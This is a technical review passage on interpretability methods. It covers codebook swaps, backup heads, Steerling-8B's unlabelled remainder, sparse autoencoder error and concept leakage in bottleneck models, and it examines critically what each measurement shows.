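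| MLP codes swapped | Score for 3 | Score for 9 | Probability of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 0.2% |
| One | 4 | 2 | 12% |
| Two | 2 | 4 | 88% |
| All three | 0 | 6 | 99.8% |

Tamkin and colleagues found that swapping one code changes little, while swapping all three changes nearly everything. But this pattern would also appear if later MLPs rebuilt the information, because swapping all the MLP codes also overrides whatever they rebuild.

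Two further swaps would distinguish the explanations. The first would change the codes in the second and third MLPs and let the fourth select its code as usual. No MLP code for 40 would then remain in the stream, so if the fourth MLP still selected its code for 40, it must have rebuilt the state from the embedding and the head codes. The second would change the codes in the third and fourth MLPs and leave the second MLP's code unchanged. No later MLP could then rebuild the state, so any remaining influence would have to come from what was already in the stream.

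Codebooks make the first of these tests easy to interpret, because the fourth MLP selects either its code for 40 or a different one. In an ordinary transformer, the researcher would have to judge whether a continuous activation still represented the old state.

Head codes complicate both tests because some also represent whole states. Tamkin and colleagues found a head code in the third block that is active on tokens at or after state 59, and one in the second block that is active after state 44. A strict test would have to swap these codes too.

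The weak effect of swapping all the attention layers is harder to interpret. Tamkin and colleagues conclude from it, and from the weak effect of swapping single MLPs, that the network stores the state mainly across several MLP layers. But here the attention heads probably serve mainly to supply the previous digit. Swapping their codes from 40 to 62 could change that digit from 4 to 6, while the current token would still be 0. The MLPs might then identify state 60, and the prediction would move toward the successors of 60 without getting closer to those of 62.

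The head codes could therefore have a large effect that doesn't show up in the measure, which is based only on how close the prediction comes to the new state. Measuring how far the prediction moves from the old state would show whether they do, as would swapping only between states with the same second digit, such as 40 and 60.

### Backups in ordinary transformers

Recent work on ordinary transformers also shows why changing one component can be misleading. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads contribute much of the signal for "Mary". Removing all three lowered the margin between the scores for the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their combined direct contribution,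 from 0.57 to 1.68.

To check that the backups caused this recovery, Gong and colleagues removed the three heads again while holding the backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57. They also developed a method that finds backups by measuring how much more each head matters once the main heads are gone. When they held the method's eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random result varied widely.

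Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring individual components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. Similarly, a researcher who swaps one code at a time in an otherwise normal run could dismiss a code that matters only after other codes have changed.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backups switch on at all. In the same GPT-2 small circuit, they found that seven of the ten heads they could test were counterweights, which already oppose the main heads before those are removed. This account would also fit Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups' contribution grows steadily as more main heads are removed.

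Ahmad and colleagues' work on true and false statements suggests that important information is often spread out. In three of their four models, two neurons together carried the largest share of the verdict, but swapping both removed only 54 to 57 percent of the margin, so much of the rest must have come from elsewhere. Making small changes to both neurons at once also affected later components more than the sum of the effects of changing each alone. Ahmad and colleagues explain that when they changed only one neuron, the other still carried part of the signal.

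Redundancy can also make a test's result depend on whether the researcher breaks inputs or restores them. Gong and colleagues cite 2025 work by Chen and colleagues on paths that behave like an OR gate, where either of two inputs is enough to produce the behaviour. Breaking one input has no effect, so that input looks unimportant, but restoring it after breaking both brings the behaviour back completely.

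The reverse test in the number task would be to swap all three MLP codes from 40 to 62 and then change one back. If the codes add up, as in the table above, the old digit should return to a probability of only 12 percent. If one copy is enough, the old prediction should return in full.

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, ran a test of this kind on a 781-million-parameter model with four parallel residual streams. They set two streams to zero at a given layer, restored one, and measured how much of the damage to the prediction this undid. On average, restoring one stream undid between 58 and 84 percent of the damage. Streams with similar contents weren't always interchangeable. When streams 1 and 3 were set to zero, restoring stream 3 undid 82 percent of the damage, while restoring stream 1 undid 67 percent. By analogy, finding codes for the same state in two codebooks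 doesn't show that the model relies equally on both.

But these recoveries don't prove that the streams contain copies. Peng and colleagues measured damage with the KL divergence, which grows with the square of a disturbance's size when the disturbance is small. If two streams have equal effects in the same direction, removing both causes twice the disturbance of removing one, and four times the KL divergence. Restoring either one therefore undoes 75 percent of the measured damage, even if neither can replace the other.

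### Sufficient codes and complete ones

A set of codes is sufficient for a prediction if changing those codes is enough to change the prediction as intended. It is complete if nothing outside the set affects the output. The swaps are strong evidence that codes play a causal role in the model's behaviour, as the Stanford AI Lab blog says, and they also show that the MLP codes are close to sufficient for the next digit.

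Swapping all the MLP codes provides some evidence against a bypass. After the swap, the embedding still contains the digit 0, and head codes can still indicate that the previous digit was 4, yet the prediction follows the new codes. So in this model, the old digits have little direct effect on the next prediction once the MLP codes are set.

This result covers only the next digit. The tokens 4 and 0 remain in the text, so heads at later positions could attend to them and recover the old state. Testing whether a swap lasts would require letting the model continue the sequence. The result also doesn't extend to models with ordinary, continuous sublayers, which have more ways to carry the old information past the codes.

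A successful swap also doesn't show that a code's label is complete. Replacing a code replaces everything it carries, including information the label omits. For example, if the code for state 40 also indicated the previous state, the swap would change that information too. The measurement wouldn't detect this change, because the permitted successors depend only on the current state.

Gong and colleagues used a more demanding test for completeness, introduced in earlier work on GPT-2 small. They kept only the heads in a proposed explanation, set all others to their average outputs, and measured how much the margin changed when they removed the three main heads. They then compared this change with the change from removing the same heads in the full model. The two changes differed by 0.47 when the explanation contained only the main heads. Adding the eight heads found by their method reduced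 the gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads instead gave a gap of 0.50.

A small gap doesn't mean the explanation contains the right parts. Another way of choosing heads reduced the gap to 0.18, but removing those heads affected the model quite differently from removing the known backups.

A similar test could work for codebooks. Researchers could keep the codes they have explained, replace all the others with codes from unrelated text, and check whether swaps have the same effect as in the full model. If the effects differ, some of the unexplained codes matter. Tamkin and colleagues did not run this test.

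### Steering the topic of generated text

Tamkin and colleagues also changed codes in language models to control the topic of the text the models generate. They looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens in a passage, then chose by hand those that were often active in other passages on the same topic. They activated these codes on every token of the prompt and of the model's output.

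The 24-layer model in this experiment has codebooks only on its attention heads, with k = 8. In the milder intervention, each topic code replaced the active code least similar to the activation, so a head with three topic codes lost its three weakest matches. In the stronger one, the researchers replaced all eight active codes in each of these heads with eight copies of one topic code. The table shows the percentage of generated texts that mentioned the topic.

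| Topic | No steering | Weakest codes replaced | All eight replaced | Topic codes | Heads changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 | 18 | 4 |
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 | 18 | 8 |
| Films | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 | 12 | 5 |
| Songs | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 | 17 | 11 |

A text counted as mentioning a topic if it contained a word from a short list. The list for video games had only "game", which could also appear in a text about football. The football list included "player", "goal" and "league". Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests 40 texts per condition. If so, the milder intervention raised the count for films from 11 to 17 and for songs from 8 to 13, and either increase could be due to chance.

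The scoring also does not measure whether the original subject disappeared. One steered continuation of the prompt "The war was fought" introduced video games but kept the war and its battles, describing the war as "only the second game to deal with one-on-one battles".

The milder intervention may work less well because the unchanged codes in the same heads still carry information about the original subject. The 18 codes for video games are in four heads, so they replaced an average of 4.5 of the eight active codes in each. The song codes replaced about 1.5 per head. The milder intervention achieved 72 percent of the full increase for video games but 19 percent for songs, as one would expect if the unchanged codes matter, though four topics are too few to establish a pattern.

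However, the stronger intervention both removes the surviving codes and adds the topic code at eight times its normal strength, so either change could explain the larger effect. To separate them, one could keep a single topic code and replace the other seven with codes from unrelated text. This would remove the original information without making the topic code stronger.

Even the stronger intervention leaves at least 373 of the model's 384 heads unchanged. Those heads can still bring in information about the prompt, and they can also reinforce the new topic, because once the model has written "game", later positions can read that word directly from the text. The final percentages therefore reflect both the changed codes and the text the model has already generated with them.

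In the one-layer model trained on children's stories, the milder intervention was enough to make 65 to 100 percent of texts mention the chosen topic, depending on the topic. For fire, the share rose from 2.5 to 100 percent. The stronger effect may be partly because a one-layer model has no later heads that can bring the original subject back. The stories are also much simpler than Wikipedia articles, and words such as "fire" and "flower" fit easily into almost any of them.

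## Models that pass on what their readable part misses

A codebook layer deletes the remainder, which is the part of an activation that its codes don't capture. If the model needs information in the remainder, it predicts text less accurately. A designer can avoid this loss by adding the remainder back after the readable part. The model then keeps its full activation, but people can't read the remainder, which may contain information that affects the output.

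### How Steerling-8B splits its final activation

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, applies this design at a much larger scale than the codebook transformers. The company Guide Labs developed it and in June 2026 introduced Clarity, a platform that runs on the model. The team that built the model also defined most of its interpretability measures and reported the results. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

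Most of Steerling-8B is an ordinary transformer with 32 layers, though it fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right. The readable part sits at the very end, between the last layer and the unembedding. There, a concept module splits the final activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + e

- **k, the known concepts.** There are 33,732 of these, each with a name and a short description. Language models tagged millions of documents, the team merged the tags into a list, and a classifier then marked which concepts occur in each passage of the training text.
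- **u, the unknown concepts.** The model learns 101,196 of these by itself, without names.
- **e, the remainder.** This is whatever is left, h − k − u.

Each concept has a fixed direction and a strength between 0 and 1 that varies from token to token. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to each token. This limits how many concepts a person has to read, but their continuous strengths are harder to interpret than codes of fixed size.

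The unembedding is linear, so the score for each possible token y, called its logit, splits in the same way:

logit(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + e · W_y

W_y is the row of the unembedding matrix for token y. The first two terms split into one number per concept, much as a score splits by code in a transformer with codebooks on every sublayer.

### Why the sum is always exact

Madsen and colleagues stress that this split involves no approximation. That is true, but it follows from the definition of e and would hold for any concepts at all. Suppose the model gives "fire" a score of 6:

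| Concepts | Known | Unknown | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well chosen | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Random | −2 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The sum is exact in every row. A reader can use it to see how much e adds to a score, but not what information e contains or whether a concept called "fire" represents fire.

The three parts add up to h, so in normal use the unembedding receives the same vector as it would without the concept module. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes cutting the direct path from h to the logits, so that "every prediction must go through concepts". This describes a model without e, but in Steerling-8B, e still carries information from h to the logits without going through concepts.

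For the same reason, good accuracy is no evidence that the concepts capture what the model needs. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, average between 48.2 and 67.3 percent. Steerling-8B can use all of h to get its results, whereas a codebook transformer would have to get comparable results using only its codes wherever it has a codebook.

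The remainder also affects the result of editing a concept. Suppose the "fire" concept supplies 3 of the 6 points in the first row. Setting its strength to zero lowers the score to 3 if e keeps its old value. If the software recomputed e after the edit, e would grow by exactly the amount k lost, and the score would return to 6. Even with e held fixed, u or e might contain a second copy of the same information.

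Madsen and colleagues steer the model in a different way, by adding a concept's direction to the activations of earlier layers. They tried this on 72 concepts after the main stage of training. About a third of the less frequent concepts never became active in the concept module, however strongly the team added their directions. The added direction could still have reached the output through u or e, so a change in the text doesn't by itself show that the named concept caused it. The team later trained the model to activate a concept when someone adds its direction, which should make steering depend more on the named concepts.

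To suppress a concept, they also lower the final scores of the tokens that the concept's direction favours. This works regardless of which of the three parts produced the scores, so successful suppression doesn't show which part carried the information.

### How training tries to empty the remainder

Madsen and colleagues apply dropout to e to discourage the model from relying on it. Dropout sets randomly chosen parts of e to zero during training, at a rate of 0.1 in the main stage and 0.3 afterwards. Most of e therefore still gets through during training, and all of it gets through when the model is in use.

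A reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent what the known ones miss:

L_rec = average of ‖u − (h − k*)‖²

Here k* is the known part as it would be if the model had predicted the passage's labels perfectly. If u reached its target exactly, the remainder would be:

e = h − k − (h − k*) = k* − k

Only the model's mistakes about the known concepts would then remain in e. But this loss shrinks e by moving information into u, which has no labels. It doesn't increase the share of h that the named concepts explain.

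An independence loss discourages u from repeating what k contains. The loss is the sum of the squared covariances between every number in k and every number in u. Covariance detects only linear relationships. For example, if a number in k is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and a number in u is its square, their covariance is zero. But the number in u shows whether the number in k is zero, so the two share 0.92 bits of mutual information.

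In the second stage of training, the team added the same penalty between e and k. This discourages the remainder from duplicating named concepts, but it doesn't make the remainder smaller. Information unrelated to any named concept could stay in e without penalty.

The measured dependence between known and unknown concepts fell from 1.91 in the first stage to 1.55 in the second, then rose to 2.86 when the team trained the model to follow instructions. The two kinds of concepts therefore overlap most in the final model.

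### What "concept contribution" counts

Madsen and colleagues summarise how much of the output comes from concepts in a single number:

concept contribution = (|k · W_y| + |u · W_y|) / (|k · W_y| + |u · W_y| + |e · W_y|)

They average this over predictions on text the model did not train on. For Steerling-8B, the average was 0.851 after the main stage, 0.876 after the second stage and 0.893 after instruction training.

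It would be natural to conclude that the remainder accounts for only about a tenth of the model's decisions. But the measure looks at one token's score at a time, while a prediction depends on the differences between scores. Suppose the model has read "le train" and is choosing between the French "arrive" and the English "arrives":

| Next word | Known | Unknown | Remainder | Total | Concept contribution |
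|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "arrive" | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| "arrives" | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 | 0.9 |

If these are the only options, the model gives "arrive" a probability of 88 percent. The concept contribution is 0.9 for both words, so this preference comes entirely from the remainder. Without the remainder, the model would give each word 50 percent.

The absolute values can also hide the remainder's importance. If the known concepts add 5 points, the unknown ones subtract 4 and the remainder adds 1, the concept contribution is again 0.9, but half of the final score of 2 comes from the remainder.

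The measure also counts known and unknown concepts equally. Madsen and colleagues varied the design of the unknown concepts in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A version with many more parameters for storing their directions had a concept contribution of about 0.90, while the compact version the team adopted had about 0.80. The known concepts matched their names equally well in both, so the increase of about 0.10 came from the extra parameters for the unknown concepts, which have no labels.

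Concept contribution also rose with training compute, both in models like Steerling-8B and in ordinary left-to-right models with a concept module. The team presents this as evidence that interpretability improves with scale. The upward trend is fairly clear, but its limit is uncertain. One curve, based on total compute, approaches 1.0 and predicted 0.915 for Steerling-8B, which reached 0.876 at the stage they compared. A second curve, which treats model size and the amount of text separately, predicted 0.844 and levels off at 0.864. The remainder's share would shrink toward zero on the first curve but stay above a tenth on the second.

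### Removing the remainder

Madsen and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without e, so that the unembedding received only k + u. Its validation loss was higher than that of the version with e throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations, its accuracy levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the version with e. Random guessing scores 0.25, so removing e eliminated almost half of the model's advantage over chance. Its concept contribution was necessarily 1.0, because there was no remainder to count. The team decided that the loss of accuracy was too large and kept e.

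In this experiment, the concepts could not replace the full activation, perhaps partly because the unknown concepts are represented so compactly. Madsen and colleagues build all of the unknown concepts' directions from 256 shared ones, so u can vary in only 256 of the smaller model's 2,304 dimensions. Without e, anything outside those dimensions has to come from the known concepts. The larger version of the unknown part might have lost less accuracy, but it would also have been closer to an unrestricted copy of h.

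Removing e may also make training harder. The gradient from the language-modelling loss can reach the transformer directly through e, much as it does with the straight-through estimator. Without e, it has to pass through the parts of the network that compute the concepts, which start out unreliable.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports a milder result from deleting e from the finished model, with only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two findings are compatible because the transformer had already learned with e available, and dropout had prepared it for e being partly missing. The models also differ greatly in size. A remainder can therefore matter more during training than afterwards.

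Multiple-choice benchmarks can easily miss a remainder that matters on particular tokens, as in the "arrive" example. Steerling-8B's design lets a reader check individual cases by subtracting e · W_y from every score and seeing whether the top-scoring token changes. If it does, the concepts alone don't explain that prediction.

### Can people read the unknown concepts?

Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a variable in the model together with a description that people can understand. By that definition, an unknown concept becomes a concept only when someone describes it. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, Guide Labs does this by multiplying the concept's direction by the unembedding and looking at which tokens score highest. The article shows a sample of 50 of the roughly 100,000 unknown concepts.

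This method usefully shows what a concept does to the output, but not what makes it active. It also interprets the model after training, with no guarantee that the concept has one clear meaning, which is a criticism the team makes of interpretability methods for other models. The unknown concepts have 101,196 directions in 256 dimensions, almost 400 for each dimension, so they must overlap heavily, and many different combinations of strengths would produce the same u.

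The known concepts are easier to read because their names existed before training, but the model won't necessarily use them as their names suggest. The team asked a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the name of each concept in a sample matched the tokens that concept makes more likely. Steerling-8B averaged 3.81 after instruction training, so the match is usually good but far from perfect.

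Another experiment with the smaller model shows how this match can fail. Early in training, the team fed the unembedding the correct labels in place of the model's own predicted strengths. When they kept doing this half the time, the rating reached about 3.7. When they phased it out, the rating stalled near 2.6, yet the model predicted text equally well. Its accuracy alone would not have revealed that the names had become less reliable.

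The cautious reading is therefore to count only k as readable from the start and to treat u as still needing interpretation. Concept contribution doesn't measure how much of the output k explains, because it adds the known and unknown parts together.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Sparse autoencoders split a trained model's activations in a similar way. If x is the activation and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, then x = x̂ + error. The model normally computes with x, so later layers still receive the error. The error is lost only if researchers replace x with x̂, which makes the model's predictions worse.

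Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from x to the error on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. The map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder, which they summarise as about half. The error's size was easier to predict, with a linear function of x usually explaining 70 to 95 percent of its variation.

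The error is completely determined by x, so a powerful enough predictor would always succeed, but Engels and colleagues were surprised by how well such a simple one did. This suggests that the autoencoder largely fails to represent certain groups of directions, instead of making small mistakes everywhere. The reconstructions were about 10 percent shorter than the originals, so the team also checked whether the map was only correcting for this. If so, the predicted error would have pointed almost exactly along x. Its cosine similarity with x was only about 0.5, so the map predicted more than the shrinkage.

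Predicting the error with a linear map doesn't make the error readable, because the map uses every number in x and doesn't reveal what the missing directions mean.

Engels and colleagues then compared the linearly predictable part of the error with the rest, which they call nonlinear. They took one autoencoder whose error split about evenly between the two and trained a new autoencoder on each part. The new autoencoders left 54 percent of the variation unexplained in the linear part and 59 percent in the nonlinear part. Features from the linear part also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that the linear part contains more of the ordinary features that the first autoencoder missed.

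To test whether the model uses the two parts, they inserted x̂ into layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and added back one part at a time. Each part restored lost performance roughly in proportion to its size. Losing the nonlinear part therefore hurts the model, even though that part is harder to break down into features.

Larger autoencoders may not solve the problem. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the nonlinear part changed little as the autoencoders grew, if the number of active features was fixed. In some other layers it shrank a little. A slower but more accurate way of choosing features reduced the total unexplained variation by 3 to 5 percent but hardly affected the nonlinear part. Reconstructions from earlier parts of the network predicted at most about 10 percent of the error.

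These figures come from autoencoders released in 2024, and the shares may differ for newer ones. Madsen and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Korznikov and colleagues, in which random baselines matched fully trained autoencoders on some probing and editing tests. If that result holds more widely, the features in the reconstruction x̂ might explain little about the model even if the error were smaller.

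Studying neurons directly, as Tigges and colleagues do, avoids reconstruction error because an MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions plus any fixed bias. But a reader who keeps only the strongest neurons creates a new remainder, the sum of the other neurons' contributions.

### Codebooks fitted to finished models

Engels and colleagues suggest adding a dense side channel to sparse autoencoders to carry the directions that sparse features fail to capture. This should improve reconstruction, but some of the information would then take a separate route that nobody has labeled. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* uses a similar route in a codebook model, CLVQ-VAE. The model replaces each word's activation at a lower layer with a single code, and a decoder is trained to predict the activations at a higher layer. The decoder receives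 the codes but can also look up the lower layer's unquantized activations.

The designers added this second input to carry low-level details, leaving the codes free to represent broader concepts. This may well make the codes easier to interpret. But the decoder could get the information it needs to predict the higher layer from the second input, so an accurate prediction doesn't show that the codes contain that information.

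The drop of up to 93.2 percent in probe accuracy, which an earlier section mentioned, comes from the following test:

1. Find the word that contributed most to the language model's prediction for a text.
2. Look up the code for that word.
3. Remove the code's direction from the vector that represents the whole text.
4. Give the result to a probe trained on the original vectors.

Accuracy fell most with the language model RoBERTa when the probe classified film reviews as positive or negative. It went from about 87 percent to 5.9 percent, a drop of about 93 percent. A simpler codebook that reconstructs a single layer did almost as well in the same test, with a drop of 92.8 percent. With LLaMA-2-7B on news articles, the drop with CLVQ-VAE was only 1.6 percent.

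An accuracy of 5.9 percent is far below the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing. Reversing every answer would give 94.1 percent accuracy. The modified vectors must therefore still separate positive from negative reviews, but they fall on the wrong sides of the probe's boundary.

For example, suppose the vector is (4, 1) for a positive review and (4, −1) for a negative one, and the probe uses only the sign of the second number. The code's direction is (0.8, 0.6) for the positive review and (0.8, −0.6) for the negative one. Removing each direction from its vector leaves (0.96, −1.28) for the positive review and (0.96, 1.28) for the negative one. The second number has changed sign in both, so the probe gets both wrong.

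The test also selects the direction to remove based on the review, and this choice can itself add information about the review's class to the modified vector. A large drop therefore doesn't measure how much sentiment information the code carried or how much remained after its removal.

The test does show that the codes line up with directions that matter to the probe. In eight of nine comparisons, removing the selected code's direction did more damage than removing the direction of another active code chosen at random. The codes also evidently capture something about the predictions that people can recognise. In a separate study, 14 people saw only clouds of the words that shared a code and guessed how RoBERTa had classified film reviews. They were right 78 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent when an ordinary clustering method grouped the words.

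But none of this shows that the language model uses the codes, because it never runs on the modified vectors and its training never required it to work from them. The same limit applies to *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, which also fits its codes to a frozen model.

Researchers could apply the insertion test that Engels and colleagues used. They would insert CLVQ-VAE's predicted activations into the running language model, once with the decoder receiving its second input and once without. If the language model performed well only when the decoder received that input, the codes would be missing information the language model needs.

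## How leakage is measured when concepts have labels

Researchers rarely know which features a language model's codes should represent, so they can't say exactly how much information a code carries beyond its label. They can measure this in concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers, usually for images, that first predict a list of named concepts and then predict the answer from those concepts. The training data includes the true concepts, so researchers can check for leakage, which is any information a predicted concept carries beyond what the true concept would.

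### A pullover that the concepts call a top

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses small pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. One version of the task has eight concepts, such as "clothes", "tops" and "shoes". Pullovers, T-shirts and shirts all count as both clothes and tops. The concepts sort the ten classes into only six groups, so a classifier that sees only the true concepts can be right at most 60 percent of the time. A standard concept bottleneck model was right 91.19 percent of the time.

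The model could do this because it passes on a probability for each concept instead of a yes or no. For example, it might output 0.97 for "top" for a picture of a pullover and 0.99 for a T-shirt. A person would read both as "yes, a top", but the label predictor, which turns concepts into an answer, can use the difference. As the researchers replaced more of the predicted concepts with their true values, accuracy fell to the 60 percent that the concepts can support.

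Kalampalikis and colleagues define leakage as this surplus in accuracy, here about 31 percentage points. The definition is easy to apply, but it misses leakage when a model's other mistakes keep its accuracy below the ceiling.

In their experiments, the surplus seems to have depended on irrelevant concepts. When each class could use only the concepts relevant to it, accuracy was 57.31 percent and the surplus was zero, even though the concepts were still represented as probabilities. In principle, the strength of "top" alone could have separated the three classes, as in Tamkin and colleagues' example of one number that carries three signals, but training evidently didn't produce that solution.

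### Yes-or-no concepts

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) distinguishes soft models, which give the label predictor probabilities, from hard models, which give it only zeros and ones. Rounding turns both 0.97 and 0.99 into 1, so the pullover and the T-shirt get the same value. A hard concept therefore resembles a code, which is also either absent or present at a fixed size. In the clothing task, two hard models reached 52.25 and 57.68 percent accuracy, both below the ceiling.

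But rounding alone doesn't stop leakage, because mistakes in the concepts can carry information. Eight yes-or-no concepts have 256 possible patterns, and the true labels in the clothing task use only six. A network could wrongly switch on "shoes" for every pullover. No true label combines "tops" with "shoes", so a label predictor that trains alongside the rest of the network could learn that this pattern means a pullover. The model would then predict the answer more accurately, even though it had become less accurate on "shoes". Combinations of codes can hide information in much the same way.

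*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 finding by Mahinpei and colleagues that hard concepts leak, though less than soft ones. Park reports no leakage in a new hard model, so the amount of leakage probably depends on the model's design and training. One safeguard is to train the label predictor only on true concepts, so that it never learns to extract information from errors in the predicted concepts. Codebook transformers can't use this safeguard because they have no true codes to train on.

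### Leakage in bits

Two common measures express leakage as a difference in mutual information. Let cᵢ be the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ the value that the model passes on, and y the answer. The definitions in Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, amount to:

concept-task leakage = I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)

inter-concept leakage = I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)

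Concept-task leakage is positive if a predicted concept carries more information about the answer than its true value does. Inter-concept leakage is positive if it carries more information about another concept than its true value does. Suppose a model sees four equally common kinds of picture:

| Picture | True "top" | Predicted "top" | True "long sleeves" |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
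| Pullover | 1 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Trousers | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Dress | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

The true value of "top" divides the four classes in half, so it carries 1 bit about the answer. The predicted value also separates T-shirts from pullovers and carries 1.5 bits, so the concept-task leakage is 0.5 bits. The true value of "top" carries 0.31 bits about long sleeves, while the predicted value determines whether an item has them and carries 0.81 bits. The inter-concept leakage is therefore also 0.5 bits. Rounding the predictions would reduce both to zero.

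Subtraction can also hide leakage. Suppose a faulty hard model switches "top" on for T-shirts and dresses. Its prediction still carries 1 bit about the answer, so the concept-task leakage is zero, but it is a different bit from the one the label promises. Makonnen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring what the predicted concepts add when the true ones are already known:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

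H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. If "top" is the only concept, this leakage is 1 bit for the faulty hard model and 0.5 bits for the soft model in the table. If "long sleeves" is also a concept, the soft model's leakage drops to zero, because the true concepts already separate T-shirts from pullovers. The predicted "top" would still contain information beyond its label, so this measure is better for measuring what the whole set of concepts misses than for checking a single label.

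Researchers have to estimate these quantities with classifiers. Makonnen and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier on artificial data with controlled leakage. The estimates mostly followed the true trend, but their size and stability depended on the classifier. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

### Why a model can score near zero

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which they control both the concepts and the rule that links them to the answer. Models classify small images of fictional robots as "Glorp" or "Drent". The rule depends on features such as head shape, antennae and whether the feet are pointy. In one version, the concepts name six types of foot while the test images contain ten, so for 40 percent of the test robots, no concept indicates whether the feet are pointy.

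The researchers measured leakage in four designs on this version, with one training run each:

| Model | Basis for the answer | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM (standard concept bottleneck model) | One value per concept | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| CEM (concept embedding model) | A learned vector per concept | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| ProbCBM (probabilistic) | An uncertain vector per concept | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
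| ECBM (energy-based) | The image, until someone corrects a concept | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

ECBM scores near zero for leakage, but Skirzyński and colleagues explain that it does so because it predicts the answer from the image, bypassing its concepts. Both measures cover only the information in the concept values, so they can't detect information outside those values. Measuring the purity of MLP codes has the same limitation, because context can bypass the codes through the attention heads.

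The scores also don't measure whether a model uses the leaked information. To test this, the researchers replaced some of a model's concept values with its own answers, rounded to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change any of the answers, so any drop in accuracy must come from losing other information in the values. In a model whose concept labels came from an image-recognition system, this lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on the robots whose values they replaced. Replacing the values with the true labels instead lowered it by 14.7 points, so most of that drop probably came from losing leaked information.

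Rounding did not reduce the performance of the CBM in the table, even though the model had a leakage score of 0.0523. Either its label predictor didn't use the extra information, or that information was in mistakes that remain after rounding.

Correcting concepts can have a large effect with real photographs too. In a model with automatically labelled concepts, correcting every concept lowered accuracy on 25 bird species from 84.8 to 44.5 percent. Leakage could explain this, but the automatic concepts may also have meant something different from the human labels that replaced them.

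### Models with a deliberate side channel

Some designers deliberately let information bypass the concepts. If the concept list is incomplete, a side channel of unlabelled variables can carry what it misses, much like the remainder in Steerling-8B. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues studied models with a side channel, as well as hard concepts predicted one after another so that each prediction could depend on the earlier ones. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, their side-channel models still responded when people corrected the concepts. But a side channel may repeat the concepts, in which case the label predictor can work without the readable version.

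In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023), Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues tested for such copies by swapping parts between images. One task was to identify 200 species of birds from concepts such as feather colour and beak shape. The true concepts are enough to identify almost every bird, so a side channel can add little. The table shows the percentage of birds identified correctly.

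| Side channel | Normal use | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Another image's side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 99 | 2 | – |
| Unrestricted | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
| Covariance penalty | 79 | 94 | 61 | 16 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 76 | 96 | 19 | 44 |

With an unrestricted side channel, swapping in another image's concepts hardly affected the prediction, but swapping in another image's side channel ruined it. The side channel evidently carried most of the information the concepts were supposed to provide. Supplying the true concepts still raised accuracy from 79 to 93 percent, so a test that only corrected concepts would not have revealed how little the model depended on them.

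The covariance penalty works much like Steerling-8B's independence loss and removes only linear relationships. It helped somewhat, but the model still identified 61 percent of the birds when it received the wrong concepts. Penalising an estimate of mutual information worked much better, but the model identified 19 percent, well above the 2 percent identified by the model without a side channel.

Kalampalikis and colleagues discouraged copying by randomly switching off the entire side channel during training. Higher dropout rates increased the concepts' share of the model's predictive power and made corrections more effective. In the clothing task, the side channel raised accuracy from 57.10 to 92.43 percent. Its outputs varied for T-shirts and shirts, which the concepts don't distinguish, but hardly varied for trousers and dresses, which can be identified from the concepts alone. This suggests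 that the channel mostly added missing information instead of repeating the concepts.

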